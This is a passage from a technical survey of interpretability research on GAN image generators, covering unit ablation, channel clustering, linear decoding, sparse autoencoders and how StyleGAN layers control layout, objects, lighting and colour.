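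The automatic choice in the table uses FID itself. For each unit, Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 pictures, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and computed their FID. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 they had chosen by eye.

Independent tests of this automatic method gave mixed results. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labelled flawed pictures from three progressive GANs by hand and applied the automatic method to layer 6. FID improved for churches (from 46.95 to 40.66) and bedrooms (from 61.17 to 48.48). For faces it worsened from 36.16 to 44.37, a larger increase than random ablation caused (to 42.10). They also found that one of the five church units with the worst scores responds to pictures that look natural. An unusual type of picture can raise a unit's FID without containing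 any defect.

Tousi and colleagues replaced FID with a classifier trained to spot flawed pictures, and used its heat maps to find which units were active on the flaws. Weakening those units in several successive layers lowered the FID to 23.96 for church pictures and 34.71 for faces. Human raters then judged about half of the flawed pictures to be normal. However, the repairs also removed glasses from some faces and changed the shape of some churches. Ablating more units at layer 6 shrank a stain in the corner of one picture but also damaged the trees and the church.

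Flaws can also involve only part of a unit. In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) recorded how often each grid position within each unit was active over 30,000 random codes. In both StyleGAN2 and the progressive GAN, flawed areas had many positions that were active in fewer than 30% of pictures. Setting those positions to zero in three early layers of a StyleGAN2 face model lowered the FID of the repaired pictures from 48.9 to 29.6, whereas zeroing random positions raised it to 178.0. When Choi and colleagues also zeroed rarely active positions in higher layers, most of the background disappeared and the hairstyle changed, so the positions there also contribute to ordinary detail.

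## Object parts spread over many channels

Ablating 20 units did not remove the chairs from a conference room, and online workers gave no consistent name to more than half of the units in a living-room layer. Both results would make sense if a generator represented many things as patterns across large sets of channels.

A layer with 512 channels, or units, outputs 512 numbers at each position of its feature map. Together these numbers form the activation vector, a point in a space with one axis per unit. If one unit represents sofas, then sofas lie along that unit's axis. But sofas could also lie along a direction that combines many units, for example with 40 units slightly more active and 30 others slightly less active, and then no single unit would match sofas well.

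### Rotating the axes

*Network Dissection* tested whether the axes are special, using AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained to recognise places. The test multiplies the activation vectors from a 256-unit layer by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so each new "unit" is a random mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the rest of the network would give the same answers as before if it first applied the reverse rotation.

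In AlexNet, the rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original ones, and partial rotations lowered the number gradually. If meaningful directions were everywhere, rotation should not have lowered it. An earlier study of classifiers had instead found no difference between high-level units and random combinations of them.

This is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with single units. A plausible reason is that the nonlinear function after each convolution acts on each channel separately. StyleGAN's styles also scale each channel separately, which should further encourage this alignment.

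Comparing units with random directions is a weak test of whether concepts align with single units. In 256 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/16), so a random direction will probably miss a concept wherever it lies. Suppose that half of a layer's concepts lie along the axes and half along slanted directions. Randomly rotating the axes would still remove most of the matches, even though half of the concepts don't align with any single unit. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units, and finding such combinations requires a method that searches for them.

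### Clusters that match mouths and pillows

In *Editing in Style* (2020), Collins, Bala and colleagues used clustering to search for combinations of channels in StyleGAN. They generated 200 images, recorded the activation vectors at every grid position, and grouped them with spherical k-means. This algorithm starts with $K$ directions, assigns each vector to the direction closest in angle, moves each direction to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. It uses no labels or information about which image or position a vector came from. If a cluster covers the mouth in every face, the vectors there must have similar patterns across the channels.

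At some layers, the clusters matched things a person would name, such as eyes, noses and mouths in faces, and beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. Someone then looked at five to ten images to name each cluster, and merged clusters that covered the same part.

Collins and colleagues compared several layers and values of $K$ by eye and chose the first 32×32 layer (layer 6, counting from 0) as the "most semantic". This is slightly later than the 8×8 and 16×16 layers where Bau and colleagues found the greatest variety of object units in a progressive GAN. The resolution of the grid may explain some of the difference. In a face 1024 pixels wide, each position of an 8×8 grid corresponds to a block of 128×128 pixels, so lips and chin can easily share a vector.

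The clusters also show which channels matter for each part. For channel $c$ and cluster $k$, Collins and colleagues compute

$$M_{k,c} = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} A_{n,c,h,w}^2\, U_{n,k,h,w}$$

where $A$ is the activation in image $n$ at grid position $(h,w)$, and $U$ is 1 if that position belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. Each channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its values of $M$ add up to 1 over all clusters. $M$ is therefore the share of the channel's activity that falls within the cluster. If mouths cover 3% of the picture and a channel has an $M$ of 0.4 for mouths, that channel is strongly concentrated on them.

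To give one face the mouth of another, the method changes the scaling factors in the styles:

$$\sigma^{\text{new}}_c = \sigma^{\text{target}}_c + q_c\,(\sigma^{\text{reference}}_c - \sigma^{\text{target}}_c)$$

A channel keeps its old setting when $q_c = 0$ and takes the reference image's setting when $q_c = 1$. The method switches channels in descending order of $M$. To restrict effects outside the part, it keeps the sum of $1 - M$ over the switched channels within a set limit, and it never switches channels with an $M$ below 0.1. Because the method copies no pixels, a bed can take on the style of another bed seen from a very different angle.

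Collins and colleagues used budgets between 20 and 100. A channel with an $M$ of 0.5 counts as 0.5 toward the budget, so even the smallest budget allows 40 such channels. A part can therefore involve dozens of channels, each only partly devoted to it.

In 50,000 edited faces, changing the eyes or mouth mostly left the rest of the face alone, while changing the nose altered the rest slightly. In bedrooms, changing the bed sometimes altered the picture on the wall. FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. An older method that pastes activations from one image into another also scored 5.4 on faces, although its results were visibly misaligned, so FID is not a sensitive test of these edits.

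### Appearances in five generators

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, separated what is in a picture from where it is. They write the feature map of image $i$ as a matrix $Z_i$ with one row per channel and one column per grid position, and approximate it as

$$Z_i \approx A\,\Lambda_i\,P^{\top}$$

Each column of $A$ is an "appearance", a pattern across channels, and each column of $P$ is a "part", a region of the grid. $A$ and $P$ are the same for all images. The matrix $\Lambda_i$ differs from image to image and gives the amount of each appearance at each part.

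The algorithm searches for the $A$ and $P$ that best reconstruct many feature maps, with no negative numbers allowed in $P$. Improving the reconstruction tends to make the columns of $P$ perpendicular. Two columns without negative numbers are perpendicular only if they don't overlap, so the parts become separate regions. When Oldfield and colleagues allowed negative numbers, every part spread over the whole picture. To edit a picture, they add an appearance vector at the positions of one part and run the remaining layers.

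The size of a part depends on how many parts the user chooses. With few parts, one covers the whole face, whereas with many, the eyebrows and teeth have separate parts. The user also chooses the number of clusters in Editing in Style, so neither method can establish how many parts a generator distinguishes.

Oldfield and colleagues applied the method to the progressive GAN, all three versions of StyleGAN, and BigGAN, which generates pictures of many kinds of object. In all five, the method frequently found an appearance vector for "background". Adding this vector at an object's location replaced the object with background that suited the picture. The method also found vectors for skin, sky and foreground in some of the generators.

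They call the background result surprising because the architectures are so different. Each generator has its own channels and its own background direction, so the result does not mean that the generators share a vector. The search starts from the patterns that account for most of the activity, and backgrounds, skin and sky fill large areas of many photographs. When the search started from random vectors instead, the first few did not necessarily match common concepts. The agreement between generators may therefore come as much from the make-up of photographs as from how GANs work.

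The background vector can also be used to roughly locate the background. On 1,000 StyleGAN2 images per dataset, Oldfield and colleagues marked every position where the vector was stronger than average and compared those positions with masks from a separate segmentation network. The mean IoU was 0.65 for dogs, 0.54 for cats and 0.46 for photographed faces. A method that finds the background by adding an offset to the latent code scored 0.48, 0.34 and 0.37, respectively.

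The locality of an edit can be measured by dividing the change outside the target region by the change inside it, so a lower score means a more local edit. Over 10,000 faces, PandA scored 1.04 for eyes and 1.17 for noses, while edits with single style channels scored 1.26 and 1.70. Five of the six methods compared, including PandA, did worst on the nose, in line with what Collins and colleagues saw. The nose seems to be harder to separate from the rest of the face than other parts are.

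Because PandA's edits are strictly local, removing a tree leaves its shadow on the ground. Oldfield and colleagues also found that editing feature maps causes visible flaws more often than editing latent codes.

### Labelling every pixel from the generator's features

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked how simple a decoder can be if it can use all the channels. They enlarged the feature maps from every layer to the image's size and stacked them. In a StyleGAN2 face model, this gives each pixel a list of 5,568 numbers. The decoder multiplies the list by a matrix with one row for each of 15 labels, such as hair or nose, and picks the label with the highest result.

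For each generator, they trained the decoder on 51,200 generated images, with labels from a segmentation network, and tested it on another 10,000. They also trained two nonlinear decoders for comparison. The table gives the mean IoU in percent, with the linear decoder first and the better nonlinear one second:

| Generator | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 65.5; 66.5 | 33.2; 34.3 | 51.3; 53.0 |
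| StyleGAN | 69.1; 70.5 | 39.9; 43.3 | 35.4; 37.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | 79.7; 81.0 | 53.9; 55.8 | 37.7; 38.7 |

The linear decoder scores slightly lower in every case, with the largest gaps for StyleGAN's bedrooms and churches. These averages are not a fair comparison of the generators, because they cover different sets of labels. The progressive GAN's average for churches covers only six classes, while StyleGAN2's covers eleven, including difficult ones such as cars and stairs. On trees alone, StyleGAN2 scores 76.3 and the progressive GAN 44.6.

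The averages also obscure the fact that a linear decoder is sometimes clearly worse than a nonlinear one on small objects. In StyleGAN2 faces, it scored 22.8 on earrings, compared with 34.0 for the better nonlinear decoder. For ceiling lights and similar fittings in StyleGAN bedrooms, the scores were 11.0 and 24.1. All the decoders did poorly on hats, scoring at most 12.9, probably because hats are rare in the training photographs.

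A linear decoder also needs few labels. With one labelled image, it scored 55.6 on StyleGAN2 faces, or 70% of its full score, and with 16 images it scored 70.2. Even without training a decoder, Xu and Zheng got reasonable segmentations by averaging the feature vectors of each class and giving each pixel the label of the nearest average. A follow-up, *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022), uses this linear separability to cluster the features without any labels.

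Xu and Zheng also looked at what the decoder could extract from each layer by itself. It often extracted the most from the middle layers, and the outlines became finer towards the output. They judged this from example pictures and gave no scores per layer, so the result supports the choice of a middle layer in Editing in Style but doesn't show which one is best.

Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021), in *DatasetGAN*, used the same idea to produce training data. One person labelled 16 generated faces, 16 cars, 30 birds, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms in great detail, taking about five hours per dataset. For each class, ten small three-layer networks then learned to label a pixel from its StyleGAN features (5,056 numbers) and voted on the label. Zhang and colleagues produced 10,000 labelled images per class this way and discarded the 10% with the most uncertain labels. They trained an ordinary segmentation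 network on the rest and tested it on real photographs.

DatasetGAN, using 16 labelled images, reached a mean IoU of 62.3 on 20 car parts, compared with 44.5 for a method that learned from the same images and many unlabelled photographs. With five car parts and 25 labelled images, it scored 57.7, almost as high as a network trained on 2,600 labelled photographs (59.4). Most errors involved thin parts, such as wrinkles and birds' legs, or parts without a visible edge, such as a cat's neck.

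These decoders are nonlinear, so they could in principle contribute more to identifying the parts. But a small network can't learn much about cars in general from 16 images, so most of the information about which parts correspond across different cars must come from StyleGAN's features. Zhang and colleagues used all the layers together, so their main results do not show which layers mattered most.

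### Single units or combinations

It is tempting to set the decoding results against the rotation test and conclude that combinations win. But linear decoding cannot tell whether the axes are special. If a matrix $T$ reads the label from the activations $x$, then $TQ^{\top}$ reads it just as well from the rotated activations $Qx$, because

$$(TQ^{\top})(Qx) = Tx$$

The rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's matches would not reduce a linear decoder's accuracy. It would not affect PandA's factorisation either, and it would affect clustering by angle only through the initial rescaling of each channel. All three methods show that a generator separates parts in a simple way, but they would give the same result even if no single unit had a meaning of its own.

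The editing step of Collins and colleagues does depend on the channel axes, since it switches one channel at a time. It could hardly work if every channel were equally active on every part. Together with the object units in progressive GANs, this suggests that many channels are more active on one part but not exclusive to it. Decoding also shows that a combination of channels describes a part much more completely than any single channel does.

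It is hard to say how much better a combination of channels matches an object than a single unit does. The best object units in progressive GANs have an IoU of around 0.3, well below the decoder's scores for large objects. But those units are on an 8×8 grid, while the decoder can also use the later layers, which have sharper outlines. A fair test would compare the best unit with the best combination at the same layer.

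### Why decoding does not show use

Even a perfect linear decoder may rely on channels that the generator does not use for the object.

In a hypothetical layer with two channels, channel A equals the amount of tree plus the brightness of the scene, and channel B equals the brightness alone. The later layers draw trees using only channel A. The best decoder for trees is A − B, which gives channel B as much weight as channel A, although changing B never adds or removes a tree. Moving the activations along the decoder's direction would add a tree and also change whatever B controls.

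Another problem arises in the last layers, where the activations are close to the final colours. A decoder may recognise the sky there because it is already blue. It would then be detecting a result of the earlier computation that led the generator to draw sky.

Xu and Zheng used their decoder to edit images. A user redraws the outline of the hair, for example, and the program searches for a latent code whose picture has that outline according to the decoder. When this works, it shows that the decoder's labels remain accurate as the picture changes. It doesn't test whether the generator uses the decoder's directions, because the search changes the code at the generator's input. PandA's edits are better evidence of use, because they add a background vector to the activations and the object disappears. This shows that later layers respond to the vector, though the generator may have other ways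 of producing a background.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. If this is right, no rotation can give every concept its own axis, because a space with 512 dimensions has only 512 perpendicular axes. More recent work uses a second network to find the axes instead.

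A sparse autoencoder therefore uses more directions than there are channels. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, its features, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them. The training objective is

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x)\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the features become sparse, not the original activations.

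Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to several kinds of image model. Gorton (2024) trained them on a convolutional classifier in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, using activation vectors from ten grid positions per image. *TIDE* (2025) applies them to diffusion transformers. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) applies them to the convolutional network inside Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.

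In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared features with single channels in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They searched for images that activated each one as strongly as possible. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, while one feature consistently produced human figures. Another responded to compositions that run diagonally from top left to bottom right, whatever the picture showed. The study illustrates the difference but does not measure it, because they judged the images by eye and described only two channels and two features in detail.

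When Szokalski and Modrzejewski added the human-figure feature to the activations during generation, the result was mostly a uniform grey-blue image with no person in it. Perhaps the change was too large for the later layers to process properly. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) warn in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder can learn features that do not correspond to anything in the input. They found that features shared by several separately trained autoencoders are more likely to be real.

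As of December 2026, no sparse autoencoder trained on the feature maps of a GAN appears to have been published. The closest recent work, *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), encourages edits in StyleGAN's W+ space to be sparse, because an earlier method spread small changes over all 18 layers and altered the person's identity. This constraint limits the edit but does not look for new axes. Gorton's procedure should work on a GAN with little change, since a generator's layers also output a grid of activation vectors. An autoencoder can place its directions anywhere, so if many of them coincided with single channels, that would be stronger evidence for object units than a comparison with random rotations.

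## Layout, objects, lighting and colour at different layers of StyleGAN

Finding the combination of channels that represents a sofa requires a search over hundreds of dimensions. StyleGAN also allows a coarser test, because each layer receives its own copy of the code. A researcher can change the code at only some layers and see which properties of the picture change.

### Mixing the styles of two images

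In the original StyleGAN paper, Karras and colleagues generated new faces by feeding the code of one face, B, to some of the 18 layers and the code of another, A, to the rest. When B's code went to the 4×4 and 8×8 layers (0 to 3), the new face had B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses, but A's colours, lighting and finer features. In the 16×16 and 32×32 layers (4 to 7), B's code set the smaller facial features, the details of the hairstyle and whether the eyes were open. In the layers from 64×64 upwards, it set mainly the colour scheme and fine texture.

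In StyleGAN's bedroom images, coarse styles basically control the camera's viewpoint, middle styles determine the furniture, and fine styles control colours and small details of the materials.

Training encourages this separation. For 90% of the training images, StyleGAN uses two codes and switches from one to the other at a random layer, which stops the network from relying on related styles in neighbouring layers. Karras and colleagues call this mixing regularisation. Combining two codes after training worsened FID from 4.40 to 5.11 in a network trained this way, compared with 4.42 to 8.22 in one trained without mixing.

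Mixing regularisation probably sharpens a coarse-to-fine order that would exist without it. BigGAN also feeds its code to many layers but trains without mixing. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) modified BigGAN so that each layer could receive a different code. Swapping the code from an early layer onwards changed the whole image, while swapping it only in later layers made subtler, more local changes. They judged BigGAN's layers to be "more entangled" than StyleGAN's.

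### Why late layers can't turn a head

*Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) calculates how much of the final image a single position in a feature map can influence. Each later 3×3 convolution spreads a value to its neighbours, and each doubling of the resolution doubles the spread. In a StyleGAN2 that generates 256×256 faces, a position on the 8×8 grid can affect an area of 251×251 pixels. This shrinks to 59×59 pixels for the 32×32 grid and 11×11 for the 128×128 grid. The average face is about 142 pixels wide, so turning a head from the 128×128 grid would require many positions to change together.

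He and colleagues tested this with a network that adds offsets to the style channels to give one face the pose and expression of another. They then switched the offsets off at some layers and averaged the errors over 100 tests:

| Layers with offsets | Pose error | Expression error |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 and 8×8 | 0.67 | 0.028 |
| 16×16 and 32×32 | 1.21 | 0.017 |
| Second 32×32 layer to first 256×256 layer | 0.84 | 0.033 |

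The first two rows fit the theory, since early layers are better at copying pose and middle layers at copying expression. The last row seems to contradict it, because the late layers copied pose better than the middle ones. He and colleagues explain that the generator could not turn the head and instead tore the face to fit the target pose. The pose detector scored these broken faces well.

Late layers are poor at controlling large shapes because each position in them affects only a small area of the image. This doesn't explain why early layers have little effect on colour, since their influence covers the whole image. A late style can recolour the whole image directly, whereas a colour chosen at 4×4 would have to remain intact through a dozen or more later steps.

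### Measuring the order in indoor scenes

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, measured which layers control which properties of a room. They trained a 14-layer StyleGAN on images of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms and examined four kinds of property: layout, objects, attributes (such as indoor lighting or wood) and colour scheme.

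First, they generated 500,000 pictures and scored them with existing classifiers. The layout score depends on whether the edge between two walls lies to the left or right of the picture's centre. A classifier for 365 types of place scores the room type, which they used as a proxy for the objects in the room, and another classifier scores 102 attributes. The colour scheme comes from a histogram of hues.

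For each concept, Yang and colleagues then took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring pictures. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds a flat boundary between two groups of points, to separate the codes of the two groups. Moving a code in the direction perpendicular to this boundary, $\mathbf{n}_i$, should add the concept to the picture, for example indoor lighting.

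Finally, they generated 1,000 new pictures, moved their codes in this direction, and ran the classifier again. They call this re-scoring:

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(F_i(G(\mathbf{z}^k + \lambda\mathbf{n}_i)) - F_i(G(\mathbf{z}^k)),\; 0\big)$$

$F_i$ is the classifier for concept $i$, $G$ the generator, $K$ the number of pictures (1,000) and $\lambda$ the step length (2). If a step raises a picture's score for indoor lighting from 0.3 to 0.7, that picture contributes 0.4 to the average. Yang and colleagues tested a group of layers by moving only the styles those layers receive, in place of $\mathbf{z}$.

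Re-scoring is necessary because an SVM can find a boundary for a concept that the generator can't produce. In a model that generates only bedrooms, even the least accurate SVM, the one for "railroad", was 72.3% accurate. The attribute classifier gives bedrooms slightly different railroad scores, and an SVM can learn to predict these differences even though the generator can't add a railroad. Ranking the concepts by $\Delta s_i$ instead identified properties that do vary between bedrooms, such as wood and indoor lighting.

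In the mixed model, each kind of property responded most to a different group of layers. Yang and colleagues also showed edits to people and asked 20 of them, for each concept, which group of layers was the most suitable for changing it:

| Property | Layers with the largest effect | Grid | People who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0–1 | 4×4 | 95% |
| Objects | 2–5 | 8×8 and 16×16 | 90% |
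| Attributes | 6–11 | 32×32 to 128×128 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 256×256 | 75% |

With 20 people, 95% is 19 people. They disagreed most about the colour scheme, for which five preferred layers 6–11. The layers for objects have the same resolutions as the progressive GAN layers where Bau and colleagues found the greatest variety of object units. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different generators and methods.

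Yang and colleagues also applied the directions for all four kinds of property to layers 0–1 alone. In the example pictures, every direction changed the layout, even the one for colour scheme. This suggests that the layer determines what kind of property changes, so a direction has its intended effect only at suitable layers.

### From a living room to a bedroom

Yang and colleagues also used the mixed model to study what happens to furniture when a room changes type. They generated 500 living rooms and moved the images' latent codes across the boundary to bedrooms, then on to dining rooms. A segmentation network assigned each pixel one of 150 labels before and after.

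Ceilings and floors mostly stayed the same. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, and beds then turned into tables and chairs. In one example, a lamp at the left edge of the living room stayed in the same place in the bedroom. Changing the code only at the middle layers also preserved the room's layout and lighting.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned which objects different rooms share and how to transform the others. The lamp is consistent with this, but tracking labels can't show whether the same channels draw it in both rooms. When a bed replaces a sofa, the generator may be converting one into the other, or the early layers may have reserved space for a large piece of furniture and the middle layers may fill that space with whatever suits the room. Comparing the active units at that spot before and after the change would help distinguish the two explanations.

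### Indoor lighting

Indoor lighting shows why the choice of layer matters. When Yang and colleagues moved the code towards more indoor lighting at all 14 layers, the objects in the room changed too, but moving it only at layers 6–11 increased the lighting and left the furniture as it was. The same approach worked on BigGAN, where scene attributes responded better to changes in the upper six layers than to changes in the lower six or in all 12.

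The unwanted changes probably occur because the SVM learns any difference between the two groups of pictures. If well-lit rooms in the sample more often contain certain furniture, the direction will also affect that furniture. Restricting the edit to layers 6–11 leaves out the part of the direction that acts on furniture, without anyone having to identify that part.

The restriction can't separate properties that the same layers control. Moving towards more indoor lighting also changed the score for natural lighting. The classifier only estimates how strongly a picture appears to have indoor lighting, so its score could rise because a lamp is brighter, the walls are more yellow, or the window is darker. The experiment therefore shows where the general appearance of indoor lighting can be changed, but doesn't identify a control for lamps.

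### Pose, smiles and glasses in faces

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, applied the same approach to an 18-layer StyleGAN trained on faces. They generated 500,000 faces and used the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores for each of five attributes to find a direction in W. They then moved the code at one group of layers at a time and measured the change in the classifier's score:

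| Layers edited | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A face's pose depends mostly on layers 0–1, much as the layout of a room does, while a smile depends on layers 2–5. Age isn't clearly tied to any particular layers, which makes sense because ageing changes the shape of a face as well as its wrinkles and hair.

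The numbers in a column don't have to add up to the effect of moving all the layers together. For pose, the separate groups sum to 0.66, but moving every layer at once changes the score by only 0.51. The score has an upper limit, so once a head has clearly turned to the right, moving the layers further can't raise it much.

The last row covers ten of the 18 layers, which control colour and texture according to the style-mixing results. These layers seem to do almost nothing here because none of the five attributes is mainly about colour or texture. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no classifiers for such properties.

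Choosing layers can also separate attributes that are difficult to separate in the code. In a progressive GAN, making a face older tended to make it male too. Shen and colleagues fixed this by removing the part of the age direction $\mathbf{n}_1$ that points along the gender direction $\mathbf{n}_2$:

$$\mathbf{n}_1' = \mathbf{n}_1 - (\mathbf{n}_1^{\top}\mathbf{n}_2)\,\mathbf{n}_2$$

The directions in StyleGAN's W space are already almost perpendicular, so this subtraction hardly changes them, and making a face older could still add glasses. In the table, glasses respond almost entirely to layers 0–3, while age also responds to layers 4–7, so an age edit limited to layers 4–7 should rarely add glasses.

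### Principal components at a range of layers

Both of these studies could find only properties for which they had a classifier. GANSpace doesn't use classifiers to find its directions. Härkönen and colleagues drew a million random codes, passed them through StyleGAN's mapping network, and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the resulting points in W. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it in which they vary most, and so on. An edit adds a chosen amount of one or more of these directions to a code:

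$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + \mathbf{V}\mathbf{x}$$

The columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the principal components, numbered from $\mathbf{v}_0$, and $\mathbf{x}$ holds the amount of each component. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 components account for 85% of the variance and nearly all of a face's overall appearance. The remaining 412 make small adjustments to shape and tone.

In all the models Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 components made large changes to viewpoint and geometry. When they fixed the first eight components in a cat model and randomised the others, the cat and background changed but the pose and camera angle stayed about the same. Randomising only the first eight did the reverse. Eight random directions did not separate these properties, so the result isn't simply due to holding eight numbers fixed.

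A single component often mixes several properties. Applied at every layer, $\mathbf{v}_1$ turns the head and changes the apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues therefore applied components to limited ranges of layers. The edit $E(\mathbf{v}_1, 0\text{–}2)$, which applies $\mathbf{v}_1$ only at layers 0 to 2, turns the head while changing gender and identity less. Applied at every layer, $\mathbf{v}_4$ changes lighting, age and hairstyle together, but $E(\mathbf{v}_4, 5\text{–}17)$ changes the lighting with less effect on the other two. $E(\mathbf{v}_{10}, 7\text{–}8)$ controls hair colour.

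Some edits still have side effects. Making a car look sportier puts it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opens its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that these combinations come from the training photographs. An edit that adds wrinkles to adults has no significant effect on a child's face, so the result depends on the rest of the picture as well as on the direction and the layers.

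PCA doesn't need a list of concepts to search for edits, but people still have to look at the results, choose the layer range and name each edit. The examples show that clean edits at particular layers exist, but not how many components lack a clean range. A later comparison of these methods with single style channels found the channels better disentangled.

### How well the layer ranges agree

Two other studies of face editing also chose layers by trial and error. The ranges from the four studies are similar for pose and less so for the other properties:

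| Property | Shen and colleagues | Härkönen and colleagues | *StyleFlow* (2020) | *Everything is There in Latent Space* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
| Smile or expression | 2–5 | – | 4–5 | 5–6 |
| Glasses | 0–3 | – | 0–2 to remove, 0–5 to add | 0–9 |
| Lighting | – | 5–17 | 7–11 | 7–18 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies have slightly different aims. Shen and colleagues measured where a change has a large effect, whereas someone editing an image wants a large effect with few unwanted changes. They also used a face-recognition network to measure how much each edit changed the person's identity. Editing the smile at layers 4–5 instead of layers 2–3 halved the change in identity, from 0.20 to 0.10, but reduced the effect on the smile by only a quarter. An editor might therefore sensibly choose layers 4–5, as StyleFlow does.

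Those numbers also show that layers don't separate identity from expression completely. *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (2026) gives an example in which the generated face looks like a different person although the coarse layers kept the original code.

StyleFlow's range for lighting covers almost the same grids as the attribute layers in Yang and colleagues' rooms, from 32×32 to 128×128. But the division doesn't hold for every generator, since *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) places illumination with geometry in layers 0–5. "Lighting" can mean the colour and brightness of a room or the direction from which light falls on a surface, and a generator may control these at different layers.

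### Categories chosen in advance

Yang and colleagues chose four categories, layout, objects, attributes and colour, before they ran the experiment, so it could not have revealed a fifth or shown that two of the four belong together. The people in the user study also chose between predefined groups of layers. Their answers support changing the layout in layers 0–1 rather than 2–5, but they can't show that the first group should end at layer 1 rather than layer 2.

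*Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) avoided fixed categories by asking people to describe changes in BigGAN pictures in their own words. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 different terms. Of the terms used more than 20 times, 48% were attributes such as "brighter", 32% were objects and 20% concerned geometry. These categories resemble the four used by Yang and colleagues, which suggests that those four were a reasonable choice. However, the percentages don't show which layers the terms correspond to, and descriptions such as "eerie" or "inviting" could involve objects, lighting and colour at once.

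A second weakness is that the same classifier selects the examples that determine the direction and then measures the result. If it mislabels yellow walls as indoor lighting, the direction found will be for yellow walls but will still score as a success. The user study reduces this risk because people judged the images directly.

The re-scoring formula is also flawed because it counts increases and ignores decreases. Suppose an edit at the wrong layers raises the score by 0.2 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average change is zero, but $\Delta s_i$ is 0.1. A disruptive edit can therefore get a positive score without moving the property in a consistent direction. This is unlikely to have produced the whole hierarchy, since human judgements and style mixing give a similar order, but small values of $\Delta s_i$ are weak evidence.

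*GH-Feat* (2023) provides a check without using the four categories or directions from classifiers. It trains a network to infer the style for each StyleGAN layer from a real photograph, then searches 10,000 bedroom photographs for similar styles. In the example searches, matching the early layers' styles found rooms with the same layout but varied lighting, while matching the late layers' styles found rooms with similar lighting. For faces, a linear model predicted pose best from early styles and brightness best from late ones. The inference network learned by reproducing photographs through StyleGAN, so the order still comes from the generator, but no one specified in advance what each layer should control.

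### Setting a style and reading a feature map

All of these experiments concern the styles that a layer receives. The feature map that the layer outputs also carries what earlier layers have computed. For example, a room's layout responds mainly to the styles at layers 0–1, but the feature map at layer 8 still contains it. Xu and Zheng decoded finer outlines from later layers, which is therefore compatible with the finding that object styles act at layers 2–5. Those styles can determine that a bed will appear, while later layers set its exact outline.

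The same distinction applies to indoor lighting. A style affects the whole grid equally, so for an edit at layers 6–11 to brighten a lamp but not the wall beside it, some channels at those layers must already distinguish the two. The earlier layers supply the lamp's location, and the edited style changes how strongly the channels that carry it affect the next convolution.

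## Single style channels that control one attribute

An edit restricted to a few layers still changes hundreds of scaling factors at once. In StyleGAN2, a researcher can instead change a single factor, called a style channel. Wu and colleagues investigated how often a single channel controls one recognisable property of the picture, and how to find the channels that do.

### Scoring the latent spaces

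*StyleSpace Analysis* first compares the latent spaces Z, W, W+ and S using three scores that Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate of the latent code matters for at most one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurately a model can predict the attributes from the code.

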